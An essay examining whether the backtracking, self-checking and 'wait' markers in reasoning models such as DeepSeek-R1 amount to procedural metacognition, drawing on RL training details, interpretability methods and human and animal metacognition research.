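# Backtracking, self-verification and adaptive effort in reasoning models as procedural metacognition

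## Reasoning models and how they revise their own work

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers. Developers train it to do this mostly through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. A well-known early example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In their working, these models break off, write "wait", and go back over a step or try another method, much as people do when solving problems. They may continue for a few lines or for many pages. Psychologists and philosophers use the term procedural metacognition for a thinker's regulation of its thinking by a signal of how well that thinking is going. Whether the models' behaviour fits this description is disputed, and much of the dispute is about how language models produce text.

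### From next token to trace

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. After "18 × 5 =" a model might give "90" a probability of 0.95 and spread the rest over other numbers. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the state at each step as the question plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. The process ends when the model produces an end token or reaches its token limit. The program never erases anything, so a wrong number stays in the text and the model can correct it only by writing more.

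A reasoning model's trace is the working it writes before its final answer. The same process produces both. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, as the software developer Armin Ronacher points out, special tokens mark where the working begins and ends, and a parser sends the text between them to a separate stream, but that text is of the same kind as the text of the answer. Writing the working down helps because each token becomes input for all the later ones, so the model can use a subtotal it has already written.

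Reinforcement learning makes reasoning traces longer and more often correct. DeepSeek trained its first attempt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without the usual stage in which a model imitates prepared solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping the working inside the required tags. The first part is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final answer. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives its values as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Neither part depended on the quality of the steps.

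The arithmetic of the method matters later, and it is short. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt received a score relative to its group:

score = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the required format, so that this part of the reward cancels out, and 4 of them reach the right answer. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct attempt scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so if a correct attempt has "wait" in the middle, training makes that word more likely too, whether or not it helped.

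Few later models rely on reinforcement learning alone, as R1-Zero did. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes the dominant approach as fine-tuning on written-out traces followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also made small "distilled" models by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 prepared examples. These models write "wait" much as R1 does, although DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning.

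### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. Partway through training, while working on a problem about nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", referred to "an aha moment", and started again from the original equation. The passage became widely known for its use of "wait". Guo and colleagues presented it as a sign that reinforcement learning had produced reflection without anyone teaching it.

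The example is rather thin evidence, because it shows the model going back to the start but not finding an error by doing so. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct. After the interruption, the model squares the same equation again, and the excerpt breaks off before any answer.

The word counts are better evidence, though also imperfect. Three experts drew up a list of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. Longer text has room for more of any word, so the new limit may explain part of the late spike.

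Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems and found "wait" and "Aha" in its responses before any reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek's work went through peer review for *Nature*, the team cut back the anthropomorphic language in its descriptions, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

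By late 2026, traces of this kind are common. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted "wait" in the output of 120 finished models and training checkpoints, mostly on competition-style mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B writes it 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, writes it 4.23 times, or about 21 times in a 5,000-token trace. A smaller OLMo model, trained with reinforcement learning directly from its base model, writes it 12.68 times per 1,000 tokens. The wording also varies. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B hardly uses "wait" and instead starts sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

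For the leading closed models, nobody outside the companies can make such a count. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains that Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much, within one of five effort levels that the developer can set. The developer sees either a summary of the thinking or none of it. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* notes that most recent closed models also keep their raw traces hidden. Outside researchers therefore have to get evidence about single words in traces mainly from open models, and many of the ones they study are small.

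### What happens in a trace

Discussions of "wait" tend to confuse the word with what a model does after writing it. Backtracking is abandoning or revising a step, approach or answer already in the trace. Self-verification is re-checking an earlier step or answer, whether or not the model then changes it. A revision marker is a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "but" that often begins a backtrack or a check. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that "wait" and "alternatively" often signal reconsideration in the DeepSeek models.

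Words like "wait" are an unreliable sign that a model is revising its reasoning. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never used the "wait, aha" tone. Such words also often appear without any real change of plan. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) therefore had a language model judge more than a million traces for actual shifts of strategy instead of just counting words. It found shifts in about 6.3% of the traces, which is probably an underestimate because the method looked only at traces with an explicit verbal cue.

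An invented example shows the pieces in place. A school buys 18 boxes of 45 pencils and gives 24 pencils to each of 29 pupils. How many are left? A reasoning model might write:

| Text of the trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18 × 45 = 18 × 40 + 18 × 5 = 720 + 80 = 800. | A step with a slip in it (18 × 5 is 90) |
| Wait, 18 × 5 is 90. So 720 + 90 = 810. | A backtrack, opened by a revision marker |
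| Now 24 × 29. Split it up: 20 × 29 = 580, and 4 × 29 is... | The start of one method |
| Easier to take 24 × 30 and subtract 24. 720 − 24 = 696. | A switch of approach, with no marker |
| 810 − 696 = 114, so 114 pencils are left. | An answer proposal: a candidate answer at which the model could stop |
| Wait, let me check. 696 + 114 = 810. Yes. | A self-verification that changes nothing |
| The answer is 114. | The decision to stop |

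Switching approaches is also backtracking, on a larger scale, because the model drops a method instead of a number. The "decision" to stop is the point where the model samples the token that ends the trace instead of one that starts another check.

"Wait" occurs twice here, but a correction follows only once. In that instance, the text ended at "800." when the program drew "Wait" and did not yet mention a mistake; the remark that 18 × 5 is 90 came afterwards. So whatever made "Wait" likely was already there in the model's processing of the sum. Two explanations would produce the same text. Perhaps that processing registered that 800 was unreliable. Or perhaps the model was repeating a pattern from thousands of traces in its training, in which "Wait" follows a finished sum. If so, a re-check was the natural way to continue after "Wait", and it happened to turn up a slip.

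### Looking beneath the text

Researchers look inside the model because the text alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. At "800" in the pencil problem, a mid-sized model would have a few thousand activations in each layer. If the model has any information about whether the sum is correct, beyond what the text states, it must be in these activations.

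Next-token entropy is a simpler quantity, which anyone with access to the probabilities can compute. It measures how spread out the model's prediction is. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro use the standard formula,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction that gives one token 97% and three others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, while four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. Entropy is tempting as a measure of doubt, and it needs care. After "800." the tokens "So", "Thus", "Now" and "Next" might be equally likely, which makes for high entropy although nothing about the arithmetic hangs on the choice. And a model can write a wrong digit with an entropy close to zero.

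A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity off a model's activations. To build one that predicts whether an answer is correct, they could collect the activations at thousands of proposed answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. They would then test it on problems not used in the fitting. In a related analysis of activations, *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that even a small pretrained model has different internal states for reflective and non-reflective text, though it seldom writes reflective text. As that result illustrates, a probe can establish that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

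Steering tests whether a pattern in the activations helps to cause a behaviour. Researchers add a chosen vector, a list of numbers of the same length, to the activations and observe how the behaviour changes. For example, they might average the activations just before "wait" across many traces, subtract the average taken at places where the model carried on, and add the difference at "800". If "wait" then becomes more likely, that direction in the activations helps to cause the word. Hu and colleagues review several studies that extracted such vectors and used them to control reflection. But a vector like this may amount to an instruction to write "wait" and have nothing to do with how reliable the sum is. To support the first explanation of the pencil example, researchers would need to find a state that differs between sound and unsound steps and show that changing it changes how often the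 model stops to revise.

Under that demanding standard, the dispute is over whether something in the model that tracks its own uncertainty causes it to write "wait", or whether it would have written the word anyway.

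## Procedural metacognition: regulating thought without thoughts about thought

Psychologists asked a similar question about people long before reasoning models existed. When someone goes back over a sum, is she responding to a sign that something went wrong, or does she check every sum? Their work supplies most of the terms needed in the dispute about models.

### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide a thinker's mental processes into two levels. The object level does the work, such as recalling a word or adding a column of figures. The meta-level holds a model of how that work is going. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level and updates the model. In control, information flows the other way, and the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops a process at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control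 to listening and speaking through a telephone handset.

Monitoring and control are defined only by the direction in which information flows, so either can exist without the other. A mechanism could receive information about a system without influencing it, or act on the system without receiving any information back, like a sprinkler that runs every morning regardless of the weather. A reasoning model that wrote "wait" after every third sum, whether or not the sum was correct, would be exercising control without monitoring.

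A student learning vocabulary uses both monitoring and control. She decides how well she needs to know each word, judges after each attempt how well she knows it, and moves on when she judges that she knows it well enough. But in one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and they later recalled only 49% of the items. They may have felt sure too soon, which would be a failure of monitoring, or moved on before they felt sure, which would be a failure of control. The recall score doesn't show which failure occurred, and the same ambiguity arises when a language model leaves its own mistake uncorrected.

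### Self-attribution and self-evaluation

John Flavell, the psychologist who coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s, understood it as knowledge about one's own mind. On this self-attribution view, someone who monitors her memory forms a thought such as "I know the capital of Peru". That thought is a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation as such, and it requires concepts like knowledge and belief. Children begin to apply such concepts to themselves at around five, so developmental psychologists who followed Flavell did not expect metacognition much earlier.

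The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a self-evaluation view of metacognition. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she describes it as the abilities by which an individual monitors and controls its own cognitive activity. Some of these abilities, which she calls procedural, need no concepts of mental states. They work through what philosophers call noetic feelings, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of one's tongue, that an answer is right, or that something in a calculation is off. Langland-Hassan writes in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that creatures could regulate themselves this way "without knowing that they have minds at all".

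An exam candidate might skip a question because she remembers missing the lectures on it, which is a judgment about herself. Or she might skip it because she has looked at it for ten seconds and no answer has come to mind. Proust claims that a creature incapable of judgments about itself could still skip the question when no answer came.

This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "metacognition". Proust complains, with some justice, that defining it as thought about thought settles by stipulation what researchers ought to find out. The disagreement is also about two empirical questions: what noetic feelings depend on, and whether anything like them guides creatures that cannot describe their own minds.

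### Where a feeling of knowing comes from

People who cannot recall a name often feel that they know it, and they are right more often than chance. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that this feeling depends on what turns up when they try to retrieve the name. He rejected the explanation that an internal monitor looks the name up in memory, much as a computer can find a file's name in a directory without opening the file.

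Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, tested this on 30 students with strings of four consonants, such as TLBN. Each string appeared for one second. The students then named ink colours for 18 seconds, reported as many letters as they could remember, and rated from 0 to 100 their chance of picking out the string from a list of eight. Here are the average ratings, with how often the students then chose correctly:

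| Letters reported, right or wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of knowing (0–100) | 17.9 | 20.8 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 87.6 |
| Correct choices (%) | 11.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 69.7 | 90.0 |

Koriat compared trials in which students reported the same number of correct letters. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the average rating was higher where students had also reported more wrong letters, even though their recognition of the string was mostly worse in those cases. A monitor with direct access to memory would not produce this error. The ratings were still useful because 88.8% of the letters students reported were correct, so reporting more letters usually did mean remembering the string better.

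If this is right, the feeling should lose its value wherever wrong answers come to mind easily. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, many of them deceptive. Fourteen students offered a name for the first Roman emperor, for example, and none of them wrote Augustus. To measure how well the feelings predicted success, Koriat used a statistic called gamma. It compares pairs of questions that differ both in the strength of the feeling and in whether the student later recognised the answer:

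gamma = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the stronger feeling went with the recognised answer, and D is the number in which it went with the other. For questions that mostly brought correct answers to mind, gamma averaged 0.69, which means that about 85% of the pairs counted toward C. For the deceptive questions it was −0.05, no better than chance. On the deceptive questions they felt surest about, students put their chances of picking the right answer out of four at 94.3% on average, but they picked it 30.5% of the time.

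Koriat's model includes as cues both how much comes to mind and how easily it comes, and correct memories tend to come more easily than false ones. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) adds the familiarity of the question itself, which has its effect early, before the results of the search matter. Proust's list includes delay, duration and the number of alternatives that a question activates. Fluency is the general name for how easily a process runs, used as a cue to its reliability. Cues grouped under fluency can conflict. In Koriat's experiment, retrieving more letters raised the feeling of knowing, but several answers competing for the same place would ordinarily make a process less fluent.

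Fluency doesn't have a fixed meaning either. *The Meanings of Metacognition* (Nagel, 2014) describes an experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who produced twelve examples afterwards rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding so many had been hard. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that background music was hindering their recall. In another study Nagel cites, people at first judged statements in easily legible colours to be truer. After brief training with feedback that such statements were false, they took ease as a sign of falsehood.

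Nagel concludes, against Proust, that fluency may guide thinking only when the thinker takes it to be about one of her own mental states, such as remembering. The music experiment fits this well, since people who blame the music are reasoning about their own recall. The colour experiment fits less well, because participants reversed their use of fluency without reporting any awareness that the colours had affected them, and it is not obvious what belief about their own minds they could have been applying.

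Proust agrees that thinkers learn how reliable their feelings are. In her account, learning compares a person's current confidence with the confidence that past outcomes would support, and adjusts future confidence by the difference. This is a form of reinforcement learning, so training reasoning models by reward does not count against the idea that they monitor their own thinking. A model trained this way could learn to use an internal cue to its own errors, or merely learn where "wait" tends to appear.

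### Children who cannot yet say how sure they are

If self-evaluation does not require self-attribution, it should appear in children too young to report on their minds. Proust reviews several experiments on this, including two that she helped to run. In the earliest, Frances Balcomb and LouAnn Gerken taught three-year-olds pairs of items and then tested their memory, letting them skip any trial. When the children later had to answer every trial, they did better on those they had accepted than on those they had skipped, so they had been skipping what they remembered less well.

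This evidence would not persuade a defender of self-attribution if the same children could also say how sure they were. Lyons and Ghetti found that skipping and spoken confidence were related in children aged three to five, and they concluded that metacognition needs self-attribution. But they had first taught the children which words to use for feeling unsure. Bernard, Proust and Clément omitted that training, and their three-year-olds still skipped sensibly in a visual task. How well the children did so was unrelated to their scores on false-belief tests, which measure whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. This lack of correlation is weak evidence, though, because noisy measurements would also produce it.

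Paulus, Proust and Sodian found a more direct separation, because they took both measurements on the same trials. Children of three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, tried to choose the right object from four, and then saw a confidence scale made of five smiley faces. They expressed no more confidence about pairs they remembered than about pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces after correct choices.

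Goupil and Kouider tested infants of 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, a curtain covered the boxes for a shorter or longer time, and the infant then pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was in a pocket the infant could not reach, so the length of the search measured persistence. Persistence varied with whether the infant had pointed to the right box, in a way that depended on the delay. If it depended only on how far the memory had faded, it should vary with the delay alone. Proust takes this result as a sign of confidence in the choice. In a related experiment, 20-month-olds asked an adult for help selectively, when the choice was hard for them.

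I would not rest the whole case on the infants.

A sceptic might argue, with some reason, that a strong memory could produce both a right choice and a long search with nothing monitoring it, since memories can vary in strength between trials even after the same delay. Peter Carruthers has built a general alternative to Proust's account on this kind of first-order explanation. The smiley experiment more firmly supports the narrower point that behaviour can reflect a thinker's success on trials where her own report does not.

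### Shea's argument: the sense that a conclusion follows

These experiments concern memory and perception. For reasoning, and in particular for noticing a bad step, the closest philosophical model is Nicholas Shea's. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, he asks what distinguishes drawing a conclusion from merely having one thought cause another. He borrows Paul Boghossian's example of an anxious man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, finds himself concluding that there is much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but even to him the second does not seem to follow from the first.

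Shea's starting point is just that some steps in thought come with a sense that the conclusion follows, and others don't. This sense is separate from validity. Michael Dummett pointed out that someone can understand every line of a valid proof and at some step fail to see why the next line follows. People also make invalid inferences that seem perfectly fine to them.

Shea's first premise is that first-order accounts, which mention only thoughts and the transitions between them, leave out the sense that one step follows from another. Hilary Kornblith, for instance, holds that reasoning differs from mere reaction in being flexible: a reasoner takes in new information and adapts to the context. Shea replies that flexibility makes patterns of transition more or less sophisticated, but does not account for the difference between steps that seem to follow and steps that do not. Kornblith's defenders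 can accept this and deny that it matters. Susanna Siegel argues that some inferences involve no self-awareness at all, in which case the sense of following could be a by-product of reasoning. This is compatible with Shea's view, because he claims only that the sense needs explaining where it occurs. But Siegel's point does mean that a system might reason well without this sense, so good reasoning by a language model is not evidence of monitoring.

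Shea's second premise is that requiring the thinker to have a second-order belief that the conclusion follows is too demanding and threatens a regress. Young children and animals lack the concepts for such a belief, and adults seldom have it in mind as they reason. The regress goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose someone accepts P and "if P then Q", and moving to Q requires a further belief that Q follows from these two. That belief becomes another premise, so she then needs a belief that Q follows from all three, and so on without end.

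Boghossian answers that the belief is tacit. It stays in the background, as a goal does while one works towards it, and the thinker can state it if challenged. The belief is not added as a premise, so the regress never starts. Shea objects that a background belief cannot explain something the thinker notices at the time, and that many ordinary reasoners could not state the belief anyway. The objection about timing seems answerable, because a tacit belief might produce a feeling whenever it influences reasoning. Much then depends on whether creatures without the concepts needed for such a belief also sense that conclusions follow. Shea thinks they may well, but the animal and infant studies he cites are mainly about memory and perception, not inference.

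The third premise fills the gap with a feeling of reliability. Compare two inferences about cards:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both are valid, but most people find the one about the green card easier, and Shea suggests that it also feels more reliable. On his account, the premises trigger the inference and the feeling together. The feeling then affects how readily the thinker accepts the conclusion, how confident she is in it, and whether she pauses to deliberate or look for more information. Experience adjusts the feeling, so a pattern of inference that has led to contradictions, failed expectations or objections from other people comes to feel less secure. This avoids a regress because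 the feeling only has to be reliable enough and doesn't need a further belief to justify it.

In the pencil example, the step to 800 would itself produce a signal of low reliability, which would make "Wait" more likely. The model would not need to think that it had made a mistake.

Shea's argument is weakest in its evidence for a feeling about the step itself. Experimenters have mostly measured a "feeling of rightness" about the conclusion. The less right people's first answer feels to them, the more they go on to reason about it, but that feeling also depends on how familiar and plausible the answer is. Shea acknowledges the difference and extrapolates from conclusions to steps, but feelings about answers alone could explain the same results. The same problem applies to reasoning traces, since a model might have information about whether its final answer is right but none about where it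 went wrong.

Fluency can also mislead in reasoning. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, 10 cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but the ball costs 5 cents. Shea accepts that this happens and, judging from other kinds of metacognition, expects the feeling to track reliability "not very well, but well enough to be useful".

### Does anyone have to feel it?

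Koriat and Proust both give conscious feelings a function. Koriat (2000) places them between the automatic processes that produce them and the deliberate actions they inform. Proust, in *How does metacognition work?*, adds that feelings come in degrees, which suits them to guiding action flexibly, and that they offer a "common currency" for choosing between conflicting possibilities. On Proust's view, a student deciding whether to check an answer can weigh her doubt against the time left because she feels both.

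A functional reading keeps the signal and its use but doesn't require anyone to feel the signal. Even some people who emphasise feelings offer support for this reading. Shea notes that nobody has firmly established that procedural metacognition in animals works through feelings, and Nagel cites the psychologist Nate Kornell, who explains the animals' performance without them. Proust herself observes that expert typists correct errors unconsciously and that similar mechanisms operate in the control of thinking. If so, consciousness may make self-regulation more flexible without being necessary for it.

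Requiring consciousness helped Proust limit what counts as metacognition. The functional reading drops that requirement, so it needs another way to limit the concept. Langland-Hassan warns that if any process that regulates another counts as metacognition, then so do swatting flies and jumping rope, because the brain constantly predicts and corrects the body's movements. Proust replies, in part, that automatic regulation of this kind does not work through feelings that an agent can follow or ignore.

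Nagel's discussion of the senses supplies one boundary. As the light fades, people rely less on sight and more on touch and hearing, in almost exactly the right proportions. This doesn't require anything to evaluate their eyesight. Neurons respond to a blurred image in a more scattered way, and the scatter by itself reduces the influence of vision on the result. Metacognition, however, requires that information about one process become an input to another. A spread-out prediction of the next token may be more like the blurred image, because it alters which token comes out whether or not anything in the model registers the spread. Proust adds a boundary based on the purpose of the regulation. In her view, the narrowing of the pupil is not metacognition because its function is to protect the eye, not to improve the information.

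If conscious feeling is essential to procedural metacognition, a reasoning model has it only if the model has experiences. Counting how often the model writes "wait", probing it or running steering experiments could not settle whether it does. On the functional reading, the question is about internal states and their effects. These methods can investigate that, but a positive answer would leave open whether the model feels anything.

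### Four working conditions

Read functionally, a system has procedural metacognition if it meets four conditions:

1. Some state of the system varies with the quality of the system's own processing.
2. That state causes changes in the processing, such as revising, continuing or stopping.
3. It causes those changes because it carries information about quality.
4. None of this depends on concepts of mind, belief or knowledge.

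Robert Hampton's rules for animal experiments, which Proust reproduces, serve a similar purpose. They require a task that experimenters can score and a second behaviour that improves the animal's performance on it. They also exclude animals that merely respond to external cues.

The words "own processing" address a worry that Langland-Hassan takes from the psychologist Josef Perner. An animal that skips a hard trial may be responding to the trial's difficulty, and "this is hard" need not be about oneself any more than "this room is hot" is. With a language model, researchers can repeat the same problem. If a state differs between attempts at 18 × 45 that contain a slip and attempts that don't, it cannot be tracking the problem alone. The state need not be accurate every time, just as Koriat's students were not. But the model must use it, because a signal that a probe can read but the model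 never uses does not regulate the model's thinking.

It is harder to establish that the state has its effect because of the information it carries. In Shea's terms, thinking relies on the feeling because the feeling correlates with reliability. Suppose a model has a state that registers round numbers, and "wait" often follows round totals in its training texts. In the pencil problem, the slip gives 800 and the correct product is 810, so the state differs between faulty and sound attempts and makes "Wait" more likely after the faulty ones. But it would do the same after 16 × 50 = 800, which is correct. The state's effect comes from the association between round totals and "wait" in the training texts, not from its correlation with error on this problem.

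A trace that contains "I think I made a mistake" uses the vocabulary of self-attribution, which a model can learn from human writing whether or not it monitors anything. A model could also meet all four conditions without ever writing such a sentence, for example if it drops a method halfway through and starts another.

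## Competing explanations of a self-correction

In the pencil problem, the model wrote "720 + 80 = 800." and then "Wait". At least five mechanisms could have put the word there:

- Surface habit. "Wait" tends to come at certain places in a text, such as after a finished sum. The model would have been just as likely to write it after the correct total, 810.
- Problem cues. The question resembles ones on which checking paid off in training, perhaps because it asks for a product of two-digit numbers. The model would tend to check any attempt at 18 × 45, sound or not.
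- Reading its own text. By the time the model has processed "800.", it has also processed "18 × 5" and "80", which do not match. It would detect the same mismatch in a pupil's homework.
- Response competition. No way of carrying on has a high probability, and "Wait" comes out because nothing else is strong enough to keep it out.
- An internal confidence signal. Some state in the activations carries the information that 800 is unreliable, and that state makes "Wait" more likely.

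Response competition is the least intuitive of these, but the arithmetic is simple. A language model gives every candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If there were only two candidates, "Now" with score a and "Wait" with score w, the formula would be

p(Wait) = e^w ÷ (e^w + e^a)

Suppose w, the score of "Wait", is always 1. If "Now" scores 4 after a sound sum, "Wait" has a probability of about 5%. If "Now" scores only 2 after a shaky sum, the probability of "Wait" rises to about 27%, even though its score hasn't changed.

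Several of these explanations may well apply to the same model. In the pencil trace, a confidence signal might produce the first "Wait", and habit might produce the second, which begins a check of a correct answer.

### Animals that decline a test

Psychologists who study animals have argued over a very similar list of explanations since 1995, when J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with a dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if the tone was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. It used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz, where it also made most of its mistakes.

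*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) lists four possible explanations for the dolphin's use of the third paddle. Tones in that narrow range had brought poor rewards, so the dolphin may have learned to avoid them (an environmental cue). It wavered on hard trials, and may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it wavered (a behavioural cue). All three paddles were available at once, so the dolphin may have been more likely to press the third when its tendency to press either of the first two was weak (response competition). Or it may have responded to a private state of uncertainty, which Hampton calls introspection. The experiment could not rule out any of these explanations.

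Environmental cues correspond to problem cues in a language model. Behavioural cues are closest to a model's reading of its own text, because an observer can see both an animal's wavering and a model's trace. Hampton's list omits surface habit because his rules for such experiments already exclude behaviour unrelated to accuracy, such as pressing the third paddle on every tenth trial.

Hampton cares most about whether the information is public or private. A friend can judge about as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. But to tell a colleague whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, which nobody else can do for you.

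Later experiments excluded more of the public explanations. In a 2001 experiment by Hampton, monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test for a favourite reward or decline it for a certain but less attractive one. They chose before the test images appeared, so they could not have hesitated over the answers, and no answer competed with declining. They were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take. When Hampton showed them no image to remember, they overwhelmingly declined. He considers introspection the most likely explanation here, but only tentatively, because ruling out alternatives works only for those that someone has thought of.

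In another experiment, by Nate Kornell and colleagues, monkeys bet tokens on each answer before learning whether it was right. They bet more on correct answers, and kept doing so when the task changed from perception to memory. Hampton objects that wrong answers were also slower, so the monkeys could have based their bets on their own response times. But Koriat and Proust think people's feelings of confidence depend on signs of low fluency, and a slow answer is one of those signs. Proust argues that the signal behind a delay is neural in origin even though the delay is visible from outside. If she is right, an experiment that excluded every use of delay would also exclude some ordinary human metacognition.

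### What stored rewards can explain

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning explains the monkeys' behaviour. A made-up example shows how such an explanation works. Suppose a monkey gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0.2 for declining. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

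p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The average payoff for answering is 0.8 for easy pictures, where p is 0.9, and 0.1 for hard ones, where p is 0.55. The latter is less than the value of declining. A monkey that stored only the average payoff for each kind of picture would therefore answer the easy ones and decline the hard ones.

However, 2p − 1 is below 0.2 exactly when p is below 0.6. A monkey that declined whenever its confidence fell below 60% would decline the same pictures, provided its confidence was accurate. So an associative model that fits the data shows only that the animal could have made the same choices without monitoring its uncertainty.

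To try to separate the two possibilities, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, gave monkeys and people feedback only after whole blocks of trials, so they could not easily connect a reward with a particular picture. Both still declined the most difficult trials. Le Pelley's argument was partly a response to this result.

An experiment with rats, which Proust describes, is more informative because it compares different attempts at the same problem. Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen had rats judge which of two odours dominated a mixture and then wait several seconds for a reward. The rats could give up waiting and start again. They sometimes judged the same mixture correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and they were more willing to wait after correct choices. An average payoff stored for the mixture would have been the same in both cases,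 so it cannot explain the difference.

A defender of associative learning can reply that a mixture doesn't smell exactly the same each time. The rat may have learned the average reward that follows each impression, and impressions near the boundary between the two odours bring little reward. This seems fair, but it makes the cue the rat's own processing of the mixture rather than the mixture itself. The explanation is still associative, but it now includes an internal state that varies with how reliable the rat's judgment is.

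### Carruthers: risk and questions

Peter Carruthers accepts that monkeys make flexible decisions that simple association cannot explain, but he denies that these experiments show metacognition. Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative Metacognition* that a monkey that declines a hard trial foresees that neither answer is likely to succeed and finds that prospect unattractive. On their account, the monkey judges a risk in the world and does not need to represent its own uncertainty. Success in the memory test, they write, "requires the monkey to have a memory, not to monitor its memory".

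Their evidence includes results from capuchin monkeys, which hardly ever declined to answer when they had two options and a guess succeeded half the time. With six options, when a guess succeeded less than a fifth of the time, they began to decline sensibly. This could mean that capuchins tolerate more risk than other monkeys, or that they monitor their uncertainty but act on it only when a guess is likely to fail.

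Carruthers has a separate explanation for animals that look for information. Monkeys that have not seen which of several tubes contains food bend down and look through the tubes before choosing, while monkeys that have seen usually choose at once. Carruthers attributes this to basic questioning, a motivating state, similar to curiosity, whose content is a question such as "where is the food?" Failing to find the answer in memory triggers the state, and finding the answer ends it. The monkey does not need to think that it lacks knowledge. On this account, the model in the pencil problem might enter a state equivalent to the question "what is 18 × 5?", which would start a new calculation without representing the old one as doubtful.

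Proust replies that the account leaves out how the animal detects the gap in its information. The animal might register only that an answer is missing, or it might compare its degree of uncertainty with a threshold. If it makes that comparison, Carruthers's questioning state includes monitoring, and the disagreement becomes largely one about words. The reply weakens the idea that questioning replaces monitoring, but it does less to answer Carruthers's main reason for not calling the state metacognition, which is that one process can control or monitor another without being about it. Attention, for example, controls perception but isn't called metacognition.

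The four working conditions do not require a state to be about another state in Carruthers's sense, so a question that arises because a calculation has gone badly could satisfy them.

Carruthers and Williams also cite a study by Toby Nicholson and colleagues, who gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task like the monkeys' and a confidence-rating task. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated, and the autistic participants did worse only on the confidence ratings. Carruthers and Williams conclude that opting out is not metacognitive, though they admit there might be two separate forms of metacognition. Since Proust holds that there are two, these results do little to decide between her and Carruthers.

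### Which explanations would count as metacognition

Surface habit fails the first condition because it does not vary with how well the calculation has gone. Problem cues also fail it. They can usefully make checking more frequent on hard questions, but 18 × 45 is the same question whether the model gets 800 or 810.

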